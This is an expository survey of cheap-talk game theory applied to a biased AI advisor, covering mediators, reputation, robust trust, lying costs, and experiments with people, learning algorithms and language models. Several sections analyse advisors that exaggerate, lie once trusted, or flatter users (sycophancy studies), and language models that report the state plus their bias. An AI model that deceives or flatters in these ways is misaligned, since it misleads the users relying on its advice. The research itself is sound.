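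A firm that hears nothing doesn't know whether the advisor was silent or the message disappeared. It would spend 0.02 if it knew that the state was below 0.04, but it spends 0.10 because the state might be much higher. This is what the advisor wants in state 0, and close to what it wants in the other states below 0.04, so it stays silent in all of them. The firm spends 0.18 after one of the two spoken messages and 0.66 after the other. The advisor is indifferent between the neighbouring amounts at each boundary, so the noise makes three intervals possible instead of two.

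This improvement must outweigh the damage from the noise. Blume and colleagues calculate that the new intervals would lower the loss to 0.0280 if every message arrived. Missing messages raise it to 0.0285, and the firm's inability to tell when one is missing raises it further to 0.0300, which is still below 0.0308.

A small amount of noise helps at every bias below 1/2 except those of the form 1/(2N²), such as 1/8, 1/18 and 1/32. Noise helps only because the two sides disagree. With no bias, the best they can do is limit the damage to the occasions when a message goes wrong.

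To find out how much any arrangement of this kind could achieve, Goltsman and colleagues studied a neutral mediator who hears the advisor's report and recommends an action, possibly choosing it partly at random. The user can ignore the recommendation. A mediator can reproduce the effect of a noisy channel or a long conversation, so any limit on what mediators can achieve applies to those too. A mediator helps only by adding randomness, because the advisor could withhold detail without a mediator.

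They proved that the user's loss under any mediator is at least b(1 − b)/3. The proof combines two requirements. The advisor must not gain by reporting a different state, which ties its loss in every state to its loss in state 0. The user must be willing to follow each recommendation, so each recommended action must equal the average of the states in which the mediator recommends it. Together these imply that

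user's loss = [b(1 − b) + advisor's loss in state 0]/3.

The bound follows because the advisor's loss can't be negative. A protocol reaches it if the user always spends exactly b in state 0, as the firm does in the example with missing messages. The same equation explains the exceptional biases. At b = 1/8, the lowest interval in the ordinary equilibrium runs from 0 to 1/4, so the firm spends 1/8 there and a single message is enough to reach the bound.

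For biases up to 1/8, the two sides can reach the bound without a mediator by talking in two rounds. In the first, the advisor says whether the state is above some threshold while the two jointly generate a random number that neither can rig. If the state is below the threshold, the advisor then narrows it down further. If it is above, the random number determines whether the advisor says any more. For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds does as well as the best mediator. Chen and colleagues find that, within the class of conversations they study, each extra round still helps for biases from 1/8 up to about 0.35.

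The table compares these arrangements at two biases.

| Arrangement | User's loss, b = 0.01 | User's loss, b = 0.1 | Advisor's loss, b = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One message | 0.0033 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| Best possible mediator | 0.0033 | 0.0300 | 0.0400 |
| Delegation | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Delegation with a cap of 1 − b | 0.0001 | 0.0087 | 0.0027 |
| Advisor bound to tell the truth | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 |

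A mediator barely helps when the advisor is nearly aligned. At b = 0.01, the best mediator improves on a single message by less than 0.1%. The slow b/3 rate therefore does not result from asking only once. In the uniform-quadratic model, no amount of cheap talk with a single advisor can improve on that rate by much. A large improvement requires either the advisor or the decision-maker to give up some freedom.

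Adding a formal report to plain talk can do harm when the bias is small. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) analyses reports where departing from a yardstick only the advisor can see, such as an analyst's own valuation model, lowers the advisor's payoff. When misalignment is moderate, combining plain talk with such a report works better than either alone. When misalignment is low, both sides prefer plain talk alone, because the intervals are already narrow and the report shifts their boundaries in a way that does more harm than the extra detail does good.

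### When the user cannot subtract the bias

A firm that learns the cloud advisor's favourite amount can subtract the bias b to find its own. But if the firm asks which of thousands of possible system designs to adopt, it may know that the recommended design is the advisor's favourite and still have no idea which other design would suit it better.

Aybas and Callander build a model of this kind in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (2024). The user picks an action, and each action has an outcome. The user wants an outcome of 0 and the advisor wants b. As the action increases, the outcome follows a random path (a Brownian motion) that falls by an average of m per unit, with a variance of v per unit. The advisor knows the whole path. The user knows only m, v and the outcome of doing nothing, which both sides like less than an outcome of b.

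If there is no upper limit on the action, the path will almost certainly reach b somewhere. In the equilibrium that Aybas and Callander identify, the advisor recommends the first action that produces b. The user knows that this is the advisor's favourite but follows the recommendation anyway. The user could go further by some amount x to try to get closer to 0. This would move the expected outcome to b − mx but raise the variance by vx, so the expected loss would be (b − mx)² + vx. If b is at most v/(2m), this is never less than b², the loss from following the recommendation.

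The user therefore loses b² and the advisor loses nothing, as under delegation, but neither has to commit to anything. For any positive v, a small enough bias meets the condition, so a slightly biased advisor in a complex setting can be much more useful than the b/3 rule suggests, even though the user takes exactly the action the advisor prefers. When the action has no limit, the largest bias at which this works shrinks towards zero as v does, which fits the 1982 result that only a perfectly aligned advisor can reveal everything.

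If the action has an upper limit, the equilibrium can exist at larger biases. The path may then never get down to b, in which case the action whose outcome is closest to b is also the best one for the user. Because the user can't tell whether this has happened, they have another reason not to go beyond the recommendation. For any bias smaller than the outcome of doing nothing, the equilibrium exists if the range of actions is short enough.

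Babbling is also possible in this game. But the equilibrium in which the advisor gets its favourite action passes Farrell's test of new phrases, because the advisor has nothing to gain from a new phrase. The four-interval equilibrium at b = 1/40 failed that test.

The result depends on the user knowing little about the alternatives to the recommended action. A firm that could cheaply try a few similar designs would know more about the path than the user in the model does, and might have good reason to depart from the advice.

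## Unknown motives, informed users and a cost of lying, 1985 to 2026

The calculations so far assume that the user knows the advisor's bias and has no other information about the state, and that the advisor faces no penalty for false statements. Relaxing these assumptions can have surprising effects, since doubt about the advisor's motives can make advice more informative and a user with better information can end up worse off.

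### Building trust and spending it

A firm that doesn't know its advisor's aims can try to infer them from the advisor's record. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a user who must repeatedly decide whether to trust an informed advisor whose motives are uncertain. The advisor is either a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the opposite of what the user wants. A lie helps the enemy only if the user believes it, so an enemy may give accurate advice for a while, then lie once the user trusts it.

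Suppose the firm thinks the advisor is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and an enemy would tell the truth half the time. One accurate report raises the probability that the advisor is a friend to 2/3, and a second raises it to 4/5. If the advisor has perfect information, a single false report lowers it to zero. The firm therefore gets some accurate advice even from an enemy, but the advisor's good record makes the firm more vulnerable to the eventual lie.

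Sobel assumed that the friend, or aligned advisor, is honest. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, let this advisor choose what to say too, and found that it may lie to avoid looking biased.

A two-question version of the cloud example shows why. Each time, the firm asks whether a workload belongs in the cloud or on its own servers. The two answers are equally likely to be right, and the advisor's information is right three times in four. The firm puts a share of the workload in the cloud equal to the probability that the cloud is right. Half of all advisors are aligned, and the other half always want more of the workload in the cloud. After the first decision, the firm learns which answer was right, revises its opinion of the advisor and asks the second question.

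On the second question, the advisor has no reputation left to protect. An aligned advisor reports what it knows, and a biased one says "cloud" regardless. After hearing "cloud", the firm chooses a share of 0.58 if it still thinks the two types are equally likely, but would choose 0.75 if it were sure the advisor was aligned. An aligned advisor therefore gains from being trusted, if only because its good advice then has more effect.

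Suppose both kinds of advisor behave this way on the first question too. Saying "own servers" then proves the advisor is aligned. If it says "cloud" and turns out to be wrong, the firm's confidence in it falls from 50% to 20%. Even if "cloud" turns out to be right, confidence falls to 43%, because a biased advisor is more likely to say it than an aligned one.

An aligned advisor that believes the cloud is right must weigh a better decision now against more influence later. If a biased advisor cares equally about the two questions, honesty is worthwhile for the aligned one only if the second question matters at most about 12 times as much as the first. If the second question matters more than that, the aligned advisor would rather say "own servers".

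Morris proves that if the second question matters enough, the advisor conveys no information on the first. The more often aligned advisors avoid saying "cloud", the more suspicious that answer looks. The firm also learns less and less from "own servers", so saying it falsely does less damage to the current decision. Both changes strengthen the incentive to avoid "cloud", until neither answer conveys any information.

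Reputation can also restrain a biased advisor and help the firm work out whether its advisor is biased. Morris finds that these benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice. The problem depends on the advisor's information being imperfect and impossible to prove. If the advisor always knew the right answer, or could show afterwards what it had known, there would be an equilibrium in which an advisor that cared enough about the future told the truth.

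### When the user doesn't know the bias

Doubt about an advisor's motives limits communication even when there is only one question. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, considered investors who don't know whether an analyst's incentives are aligned with theirs. They found that any such doubt prevents analysts from fully revealing what they know, so analysts use broad categories, much like the rankings that brokerages publish.

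Under certain conditions, an aligned analyst can credibly convey bad news about a stock, but never good news. Reports that go against the suspected bias are easier to believe, as they are with a cloud advisor whose bias is known.

But uncertainty about the bias can also help. In *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, Li and Madarasz (2008) compared advisors who must disclose their bias with advisors who need not, and found that in many cases both the advisor and the person advised do better without disclosure.

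Suppose half of all advisors want 0.3 more cloud spending than is right and the other half want 0.3 less. If the firm knew which kind it had, a single message could not convey any information at a bias this large, and the firm's loss would be 0.083.

If the firm doesn't know whether the advisor wants more or less spending, the advisor can still convey some information with two phrases, "high" and "low". An advisor that wants more spending says "high" whenever the state is above 0.2, and one that wants less says "high" only above 0.8. The firm spends 0.66 after "high" and 0.34 after "low", and neither kind of advisor would gain by switching phrases. The firm's loss falls to 0.058, and the advisor's falls from 0.173 to 0.090.

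An advisor known to want more would say "high" too readily for users to believe it. Here the word stays informative because half the advisors are reluctant to use it. This particular gain would disappear if every AI provider sold cloud computing and none sold servers, since all the biases would then be in the same direction.

### Trusting moderate recommendations

In all these models the user knows what a misaligned advisor would want, even without knowing which kind of advisor it has. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) assume less in *Robust Trust*. Their advisor reports its belief truthfully with a known probability, and otherwise it might say anything. The user chooses the rule that does best if the misaligned advisor behaves in the most damaging way possible. Dworczak and Smolin use the worst case because the user can't rule out any particular behaviour, not because they assume a misaligned AI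 is hostile.

Under the best rule, the user takes reported beliefs at face value if they fall within a set called the "trust region". The user treats any report outside the region as if it were a suitable report on its boundary.

For a yes-or-no question, the trust region is a range of probabilities. Suppose the firm again asks whether a workload belongs in the cloud, and the two answers are equally likely to be right. The advisor now reports a probability, and an honest report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the advisor has a 90% chance of being aligned, the firm should accept reports between about 24% and 76% as given, and treat a report of 95% as 76%. If the chance is 99%, the region widens to between 8% and 92%.

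With squared errors and 90% alignment, this rule guarantees the firm an expected loss of at most 0.203. If the firm ignored the advisor, it would lose 0.25. If it believed every report, it could lose up to 0.225, because a misaligned advisor could claim certainty in the wrong answer. An advisor that was always honest would reduce the loss to 0.167.

For yes-or-no questions, the firm can guarantee a benefit only if the probability of alignment is above one half. At or below one half, a misaligned advisor could send misleading reports often enough to cancel out the honest ones. Cancelling them out is harder when a question has more possible answers, and the threshold can then be as low as one divided by the number of answers.

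Dworczak and Smolin contrast this with cheap talk under a constant bias. Their user learns everything about moderate beliefs and cannot distinguish extreme ones, whereas a biased advisor in the 1982 model is vague throughout the range. If the user has only two possible actions and no information of its own, the best rule is almost always to trust every report or none, rather than to clip.

### Users with information of their own

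A firm might do its own research before consulting a biased advisor. Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, shows that this research can lead the advisor to reveal less, which may leave the firm worse off overall.

In her simplest example, the state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and the advisor wants an action 1/3 too high. A firm with no information of its own can learn from the advisor whether the state is 0. If the advisor falsely denied that the state was 0, the firm would choose an action of 3/4, much more than the 1/3 the advisor wants in that state. The firm's loss is 0.042.

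Now the firm gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. If the state is 0 and the advisor denies it, the firm will usually choose an action of 1/2 because of its signal, and otherwise it will choose 0.65. The advisor prefers both to 3/4. Its expected loss from lying is 0.050, compared with 0.111 from telling the truth, which would lead to an action of 0. The advisor therefore lies, so the firm can't believe its messages and has to rely on the signal alone. The firm's loss rises to 0.071.

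The firm's private information protects the advisor from the worst consequences of exaggerating, which encourages exaggeration. But it also prevents the advisor from predicting exactly how the firm will respond. This discourages vague messages, because the firm's action depends more on its own signal when the message is vaguer. Moreno de Barreda proves that with squared losses, the protection can outweigh the uncertainty enough to end communication altogether. This happens for any bias if the firm's signal is precise enough.

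An intermediate signal can leave the firm with about the same loss as having no signal. In the uniform-quadratic model with b = 0.05, the best advice to a firm without a signal divides the range at 0.133 and 0.467, and the firm's loss is 0.0159. If the firm has a normally distributed signal with a standard deviation of 0.3, the boundaries move to 0.086 and 0.39. The coarser advice alone would raise the loss to 0.0213, and the signal reduces it only to 0.0162. The signal's standard deviation must be below about 0.17 for the firm to have a smaller loss than it would without a signal.

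The firm can't easily avoid the problem by promising not to look at its private information, because once the advisor has spoken, looking can only help. In some models, though, private information doesn't harm communication. Moreno de Barreda cites earlier work in which an advisor wants to seem honest, and a user who can cross-check its statements learns more from it. An advisor that minds large misses much more than squared losses imply may also tell an informed user more.

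### Public news that changes the bias

News about something else can also affect what an advisor is willing to say. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) considers a headquarters choosing factory capacity. A regional manager knows local conditions, but neither side knows future demand. Both want more capacity when demand is strong, but the manager's preferred capacity rises by more.

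If a public forecast comes out before the manager speaks, the expected gap between the two preferred capacities becomes the manager's effective bias. The conversation is then the 1982 game with that bias. The forecast contains no information about local conditions, but it changes how many intervals the manager can credibly distinguish.

Suppose a cloud advisor's bias is 0.05 when demand is weak and 0.25 when it is strong, and demand is strong a quarter of the time. Without a forecast, the effective bias is the average, 0.10, and the loss from imperfect advice is 0.0308. With a fully accurate public forecast, the advisor could convey three intervals when demand is weak but no information when it is strong, and the average loss would rise to 0.0328.

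A vaguer forecast does better than both. Suppose the firm publishes "weak demand" in a third of all cases and "uncertain" in the rest, including every case of strong demand. After "uncertain", the effective bias is 0.125, low enough for two intervals, and the average loss falls to 0.0296. The firm can still use the detailed forecast privately for its own planning, because the advisor's incentives depend only on what the firm publishes.

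A forecast can spread the bias across different reports but can't lower its average. Whether spreading helps depends on how quickly advice deteriorates as the bias rises. In Jain and Roy's main example, full publication would allow five intervals after weak-demand news and none after strong-demand news, while the best forecast allows either four or two, never three. In the cases they examined numerically, forecasts that skip a number this way were uncommon and reduced the loss by up to about 10%.

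### Advisors that seek approval

The objective of a model trained on users' ratings may depend on how satisfied a user feels, as well as on what the user does. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) studies an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and the user's perceived welfare. This gives the AI an incentive to tilt its answers towards what the user would like to be true.

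A sophisticated user anticipates the AI's bias and corrects for the predictable part. The user still learns less, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts and no correction can recover the information they omit. A naive user underestimates the AI's incentive to accommodate users and mistakes accommodation for information. As a result, political preferences distort factual beliefs, and users become more polarized. When more users are sophisticated, more of them interpret the messages well, but the AI may respond by making its messages less informative.

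Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed users get more informative and less tilted advice, the opposite of Moreno de Barreda's result. In Moreno de Barreda's model, the advisor wants the user to take a higher action, and the user's own information makes exaggeration safer. An AI that instead wants its user to feel well served presumably has less to gain from flattering someone who already knows the facts.

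The distortion matters most when users' preferences and prior beliefs diverge, because the AI has less reason to distort its answers for someone who already believes what they want to believe. This differs from the usual picture of an echo chamber. It also suggests a way to audit a model. A researcher who can't change the facts can still estimate how much the answers respond to them by varying a simulated user's stated preferences and beliefs independently.

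Current systems show evidence of approval-seeking. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the queries involved deception or illegal acts. The study's 2025 preprint reports that sycophancy also increased users' trust, and notes that training on positive feedback can amplify the sycophancy.

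Users may still be better off with the advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that consulting AI made people's choices less polarized on average, and more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect on polarization. At current levels of sycophancy, the useful information seems to outweigh the flattery in the settings tested, although the balance may differ for questions closer to people's identity.

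### When lying has a price

Training an AI to be honest might give it something like a cost of lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a cost to the 1982 model. In its main example, an advisor that claims the state is m when it is s incurs a penalty of k(m − s)², on top of its usual loss from the firm's action. A larger k means a larger penalty for the same lie, and when k is zero, lying carries no penalty, as in the 1982 model.

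An advisor that wants more spending will exaggerate a little for any finite k, however large, because the penalty for a very small lie is close to zero while a slightly higher action brings the advisor a real benefit. The firm expects this and discounts the claim. If the advisor told the truth, the firm would infer a lower state than the real one, so the advisor has to exaggerate to be understood correctly.

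The advisor exaggerates up to the point where the gain from exaggerating slightly more equals the extra penalty. Suppose the advisor always adds e and the firm always subtracts it. Raising the claim by a tiny amount d raises the action by d, which gains the advisor about 2bd, but it also raises the penalty by about 2ked. The two are equal when e = b/k.

In state 0, though, there is no lower state that the firm could confuse with this one, so the advisor can tell the truth. From there the exaggeration builds up gradually towards b/k, following the formula

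m − s = (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b)),

where the e on the right is the mathematical constant 2.718.

Near the top of the range, the advisor can't keep exaggerating by the same amount, because it can't claim more than 1. With b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, it exaggerates by nearly 0.2 in most states, so it would reach that limit at about 0.8. It stops making claims that reveal the exact state somewhat earlier, at 0.758. In that state it could claim 0.957, and the firm would correctly spend 0.758. Or it could claim 1, incur a larger penalty and get spending of 0.879, much closer to the 0.858 it wants. The two options are equally good for the advisor in that state, and in every higher state it claims 1.

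| Right share | Advisor's claim | Firm spends | Advisor wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.10 |

Almost every claim the advisor makes is false, yet the firm learns the exact right share about three quarters of the time. If the right share were 0.30 and the advisor truthfully said so, the firm would spend only 0.14. In ordinary cheap talk with the same bias, the firm would learn only whether the right share was above or below 0.30.

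A higher cost of lying makes the advice more informative and reduces the exaggeration. These are the results for b = 0.1.

| Cost of lying, k | States revealed exactly | Largest exaggeration among them | User's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | – | 0.0308 |
| 0.1 | below 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.0132 |
| 0.25 | below 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.0045 |
| 0.5 | below 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | below 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

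A very small penalty may not increase the information the advisor conveys. If k is 0.0075 or less, there is an equilibrium in which the advisor claims 1 in every state and uses costless differences in wording to convey the same two intervals as before.

At k = 0.5 the advisor also gains from the penalty. Its expected loss, including the penalty itself, is about 0.025, compared with 0.041 under cheap talk. The penalty partly replaces the promise of honesty that a cheap-talk advisor would like to make but can't keep.

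A cost of lying also weakens the case for delegation. When lying is free and b = 0.1, delegation beats advice, leaving the firm with a loss of 0.0100. At k = 0.25 advice does better, and Kartik's calculations show that this holds for every bias once k is at least 0.25. With a cost of lying, a single message conveys something whenever b is below k + 1/4, whereas cheap talk requires b to be below 1/4.

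These results depend on choosing equilibria in which the advisor separates low states and pools high ones. Kartik defends this choice with a standard kind of argument about how users should interpret unexpected messages. The firm must know both b and k to work out the state from the claim. For an AI system, it would have to infer k from how training shaped the system's behaviour.

Honesty training could also leave an advisor free to be vague, since a vague statement can be true. Kartik considers an advisor that can make vague but true statements without penalty. The same outcome is still possible if the user is sceptical enough to treat "between 0.3 and 1" as a claim of 0.3, because vagueness then gains the advisor nothing. If the user gives vague answers the benefit of the doubt, the advisor loses this reason to be precise. There is also an equilibrium in which the advisor always withholds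 its information.

Credulous users can have much the same effect as a cost of lying. If some users take every number literally, a huge exaggeration would make them spend more than even the advisor wants. Kartik shows that when a fraction q of users are credulous, the advisor behaves as if k were q/(1 − q), so one credulous user in three corresponds to k = 0.5. The cost is then lowest when the advisor claims s + b, the action it wants, rather than when it tells the truth.

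Wherever the advisor reveals the state exactly to sophisticated users, it does so by claiming more than s + b. Sophisticated users can infer the right share from this claim, but credulous users believe it, overspend by more than the advisor's bias, and would have done better to let the advisor decide.

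## Whether people, learning algorithms and language models behave as predicted, 1995 to 2026

The 1982 model predicts that an advisor will convey less information as its bias grows, and never more than the most informative equilibrium allows. Both predictions are easy to test. Experimenters tested them first on people, whom they paid according to the model's rules, and later on learning algorithms and language models.

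### People

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, ran the first direct test. The advisor saw a number from 1 to 4 and sent a message, and the user then chose a number from 1 to 4. As the two sides' preferences diverged, messages became less informative. Users' choices matched the number the advisor had seen less often, though this effect was weak between neighbouring levels of divergence.

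The design made it hard to tell which equilibrium people were playing. A user who learns nothing does equally well choosing 2 or 3. If that user happens to choose 2 on hearing "2" and 3 on hearing "3", babbling looks like full revelation half the time.

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) points out this problem and avoids it with a finer grid. The states were the odd numbers from 1 to 9, and users could choose any whole number in that range. If the state was s and the user chose a, the user earned 110 − 10|s − a|^1.4 points and the advisor earned 110 − 10|s + d − a|^1.4. The bias d was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4, which is about 0.06, 0.15, 0.25 or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The players, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, never had the same partner twice, so nobody could build a reputation.

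Advisors completed the sentence "The number I received is …". They could be vague only by choosing a set of numbers and having the computer draw one at random, and the user saw only the number drawn. For each correlation between state, message and action, the table gives the prediction of the most informative equilibrium, then the observed figure.

| Bias d | What the equilibrium reveals | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
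| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | every state | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | whether the state is at most 3 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | whether the state is 1 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | nothing | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

All three correlations fell as the bias rose, as predicted. But at the three larger biases, messages tracked the state more closely than they would in equilibrium, and users relied on them more. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication.

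The evidence that advisors reveal more than predicted is much stronger at d = 4 than at 1.2 or 2. The predicted correlations of 0.75 and 0.50 at the two smaller biases assume that a vague advisor lets the computer pick a random number from the interval. An advisor who instead used one fixed number for each interval would reveal exactly as much, but the predicted correlations would be 0.87 and 0.71, only slightly below the observed 0.90 and 0.73. Users' actions at these two biases followed the state a little less closely than in equilibrium. At d = 4 the choice of numbers makes no difference, because the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information and every correlation should be zero.

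The extra information did not help the users. At d = 4, they averaged 65.8 points, but would have averaged 71.6 if they had ignored every message and always chosen 5. Advisors averaged 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 under babbling. When an advisor reported a 5, the state averaged 3.25, so the message was informative, but users who took it literally chose too high a number.

The theory also predicts that, in equilibrium, advice can't shift the user's average action, but *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* reanalysed the same experiment and found a shift in every version.

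### Why people overcommunicate

In theory, the cycle of exaggerating and discounting never ends, but real people may stop after a step or two. Economists call this explanation level-k reasoning. In its simplest version, some advisors tell the truth and some users believe whatever they hear. A slightly more sophisticated advisor expects to be believed and reports s + d, the action it wants. A similarly sophisticated user expects this and subtracts d. Messages stay informative because the chain starts from the truth and people don't follow it far.

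The reports of 5 at d = 4 fit this explanation. The state was 1 in 44% of these cases, as expected from an advisor who adds 4, and 5 in 29%, as expected from an honest advisor. Cai and Wang could assign about three quarters of their subjects to one of these types. A simulation with the same mix of types and some random noise produced payoffs and correlations close to those observed. The simulation also suggests why average payoffs stayed near the equilibrium predictions even though individuals did not play the equilibrium. Advisors and users of different types met at random, and their gains and losses from mismatched expectations tended to cancel out.

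Cai and Wang obtained a similar fit with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players have correct beliefs about each other but sometimes choose a worse option by mistake. They found no sign over 31 rounds that experience would remove the effect. People also did not seem to be deferring to an expert, since the results hardly changed when advisors had only a noisy signal of the state.

In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer recorded where advisors looked on the screen and found that the pattern fitted level-k reasoning. By combining the messages with eye-tracking data, the researchers could predict the true state about twice as often as equilibrium would allow, and users with the same predictions could have earned 16 to 21% more. *Cheap Talk Games* repeated the experiment with Taiwanese subjects and again found overcommunication. A simplified game with three states instead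 of five produced results closer to equilibrium, as one would expect if overcommunication is partly due to the difficulty of the reasoning.

Some people may also dislike lying, which would act like the lying cost in Kartik's model. Later experiments in which teams made the decisions suggest that this dislike plays a smaller role. Most of the truthful messages were the team's best reply given its beliefs about its opponents, and a team's honesty in a non-strategic setting was a poor predictor of its honesty in the game.

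### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, put one learning algorithm in the advisor's place and another in the user's. Such algorithms have no feelings about lying and do not reason about their opponents. There were six possible states (0 to 1 in steps of 0.2), six messages and eleven actions.

The advisor's algorithm keeps a table that estimates the payoff from each message in each state. After each round it moves the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff it has just received. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, though less often over time. The user's algorithm works the same way, but its table estimates the payoff from each action after each message. Neither algorithm stores any other information about past rounds.

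Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 bias levels between 0 and 0.5. Every run settled, typically within a million rounds, and most ended in an equilibrium. At the few bias levels where the outcome was not quite an equilibrium, neither side could have gained more than about 0.00085 on average by changing its behaviour.

In this game, full revelation is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, which is half the distance between states, and babbling is the only equilibrium once the bias exceeds 0.3. Between those levels, the algorithms reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. They switched to the less informative one when the advisor had become nearly indifferent between the two.

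At lower biases, the learning algorithms conveyed less than they could have. They revealed everything only when the bias was almost zero, and by a bias of about 0.05 they were already playing the equilibrium that is the best available at a bias just above 0.1. More experimentation brought them closer to the best equilibrium. When they had only three messages, they tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium that three messages could support.

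So these algorithms undercommunicate, if anything. Condorelli and Furlan think this matches the human evidence and cite Cai and Wang, although that paper's title refers to overcommunication. Cai and Wang's experiment gives some support to both readings. At intermediate biases, the students' messages followed the state more closely than in equilibrium, but their actions followed it less closely.

When low states were more likely than high ones, the user's algorithm did worse than it would have by ignoring the advisor, and the advisor's did better. Condorelli and Furlan suspect this happened because the user had several equally good replies to some messages, but the result has no good explanation so far. All of their findings come from simulation, since nobody has proved that two algorithms learning from each other in this way must converge.

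### What can be proved when only the advisor learns

The mathematics becomes manageable if the user doesn't have to learn. Calvano and colleagues assume that the user always knows how the advisor currently chooses its messages, and responds to each message by choosing the average of the states in which the advisor would send it. The advisor learns from a table much as before, but never completely stops experimenting.

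If the advisor and user have the same preferences, babbling cannot last. Suppose the advisor sends every message equally often in every state, so the user always chooses 0.5. By chance, the advisor starts to send one message slightly more often when the state is 0.9. The user's reply to that message then rises a little above 0.5, which is better for the advisor when the state is high and worse when it is low. The advisor therefore sends the message more often in high states and less often in low ones, and the user can infer from it that the state is more likely to be high.

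Calvano and colleagues prove that the same force rules out any code much less informative than full revelation. Any code the advisor settles on must identify the middle state and use each message for an unbroken run of states. Neighbouring runs can differ in length by at most one state.

This last condition comes from comparing two distances. The end state of a run of n states is (n − 1)/2 steps from the average of its own run and (m + 1)/2 steps from the average of a neighbouring run of m states. If n = m + 2, these distances are equal, so the advisor starts to use both messages in that state, and the longer run breaks up.

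With 21 states, the least informative code that meets these conditions has runs of one, two, three and four states on each side of the middle, and it still gives the user 98% of the benefit of full revelation. The user is guaranteed at least this much if learning settles down and the remaining experimentation is small enough. This guaranteed share approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

In simulations that started from babbling, the final share ranged from 98.0% to 99.5%, so the worst case does occur. Even simulations that started from full revelation ended slightly below 100%. Because the advisor sometimes experiments, any message may be a random trial, so the user chooses an action closer to 0.5. The advisor learns to compensate by exaggerating towards the nearer end of the range, and the most extreme states then get the same message. This rarely happened when the advisor reduced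 its experimentation very slowly.

The guarantee covers only an unbiased advisor. Calvano and colleagues prove that if the bias is more than half the distance between states (1/40 with 21 states), the advisor's behaviour cannot settle on an equilibrium or anywhere else, so it must keep changing.

In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states instead share one or more messages, and below them the advisor reveals almost everything in a code that keeps changing. In each of these lower states, the advisor learns to send a higher state's message, and in that higher state it then switches to another. Eventually the advisor sends the lowest state's old message only in occasional experiments. The user treats that message as uninformative and chooses about 0.5, which makes the message attractive to the advisor in states near the middle, and the cycle continues.

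Both sides earned more on average than in the best equilibrium of the 1982 model. But this result comes from simulations, and no proof guarantees a minimum amount of information when the advisor is biased. The result also depends on the user keeping up with the code, and few people could follow one that kept changing. It still holds if the user has to learn but does so faster than the advisor. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower user would get less information.

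Unlike this advisor, the biased advisor in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations settled into stable behavior. This might be because experimentation in their simulations faded to zero, or because their user learned no faster than the advisor.

### Language models that report the state plus their bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the uniform-quadratic game to eight language models. Each prompt stated the exact state, the bias and the advisor's aim, and asked for one short message. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stressed accurate and honest communication. They tried 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt. Their preregistered plan covered four models and 12,000 calls, but they then added four reasoning models and further prompts, for a total of 39,569 calls.

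They summarised the results for seven of the eight models, leaving out Llama-3.3-70B because more than 16% of its replies broke the required format. The table uses the 20-bin information scale, on which full revelation scores 1. Each model's loss is calculated on the assumption that the user has worked out how that model speaks.

| Bias b | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models | Advisor's loss in equilibrium | Models' median loss |
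| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

The language models revealed less information as their bias rose, as people do, but still far more than the equilibrium level. They mostly reported the state plus their bias, like the students who reported s + d in Cai and Wang's experiment. With b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling a model to maximise its payoff rather than communicate honestly made almost no difference to how much it revealed.

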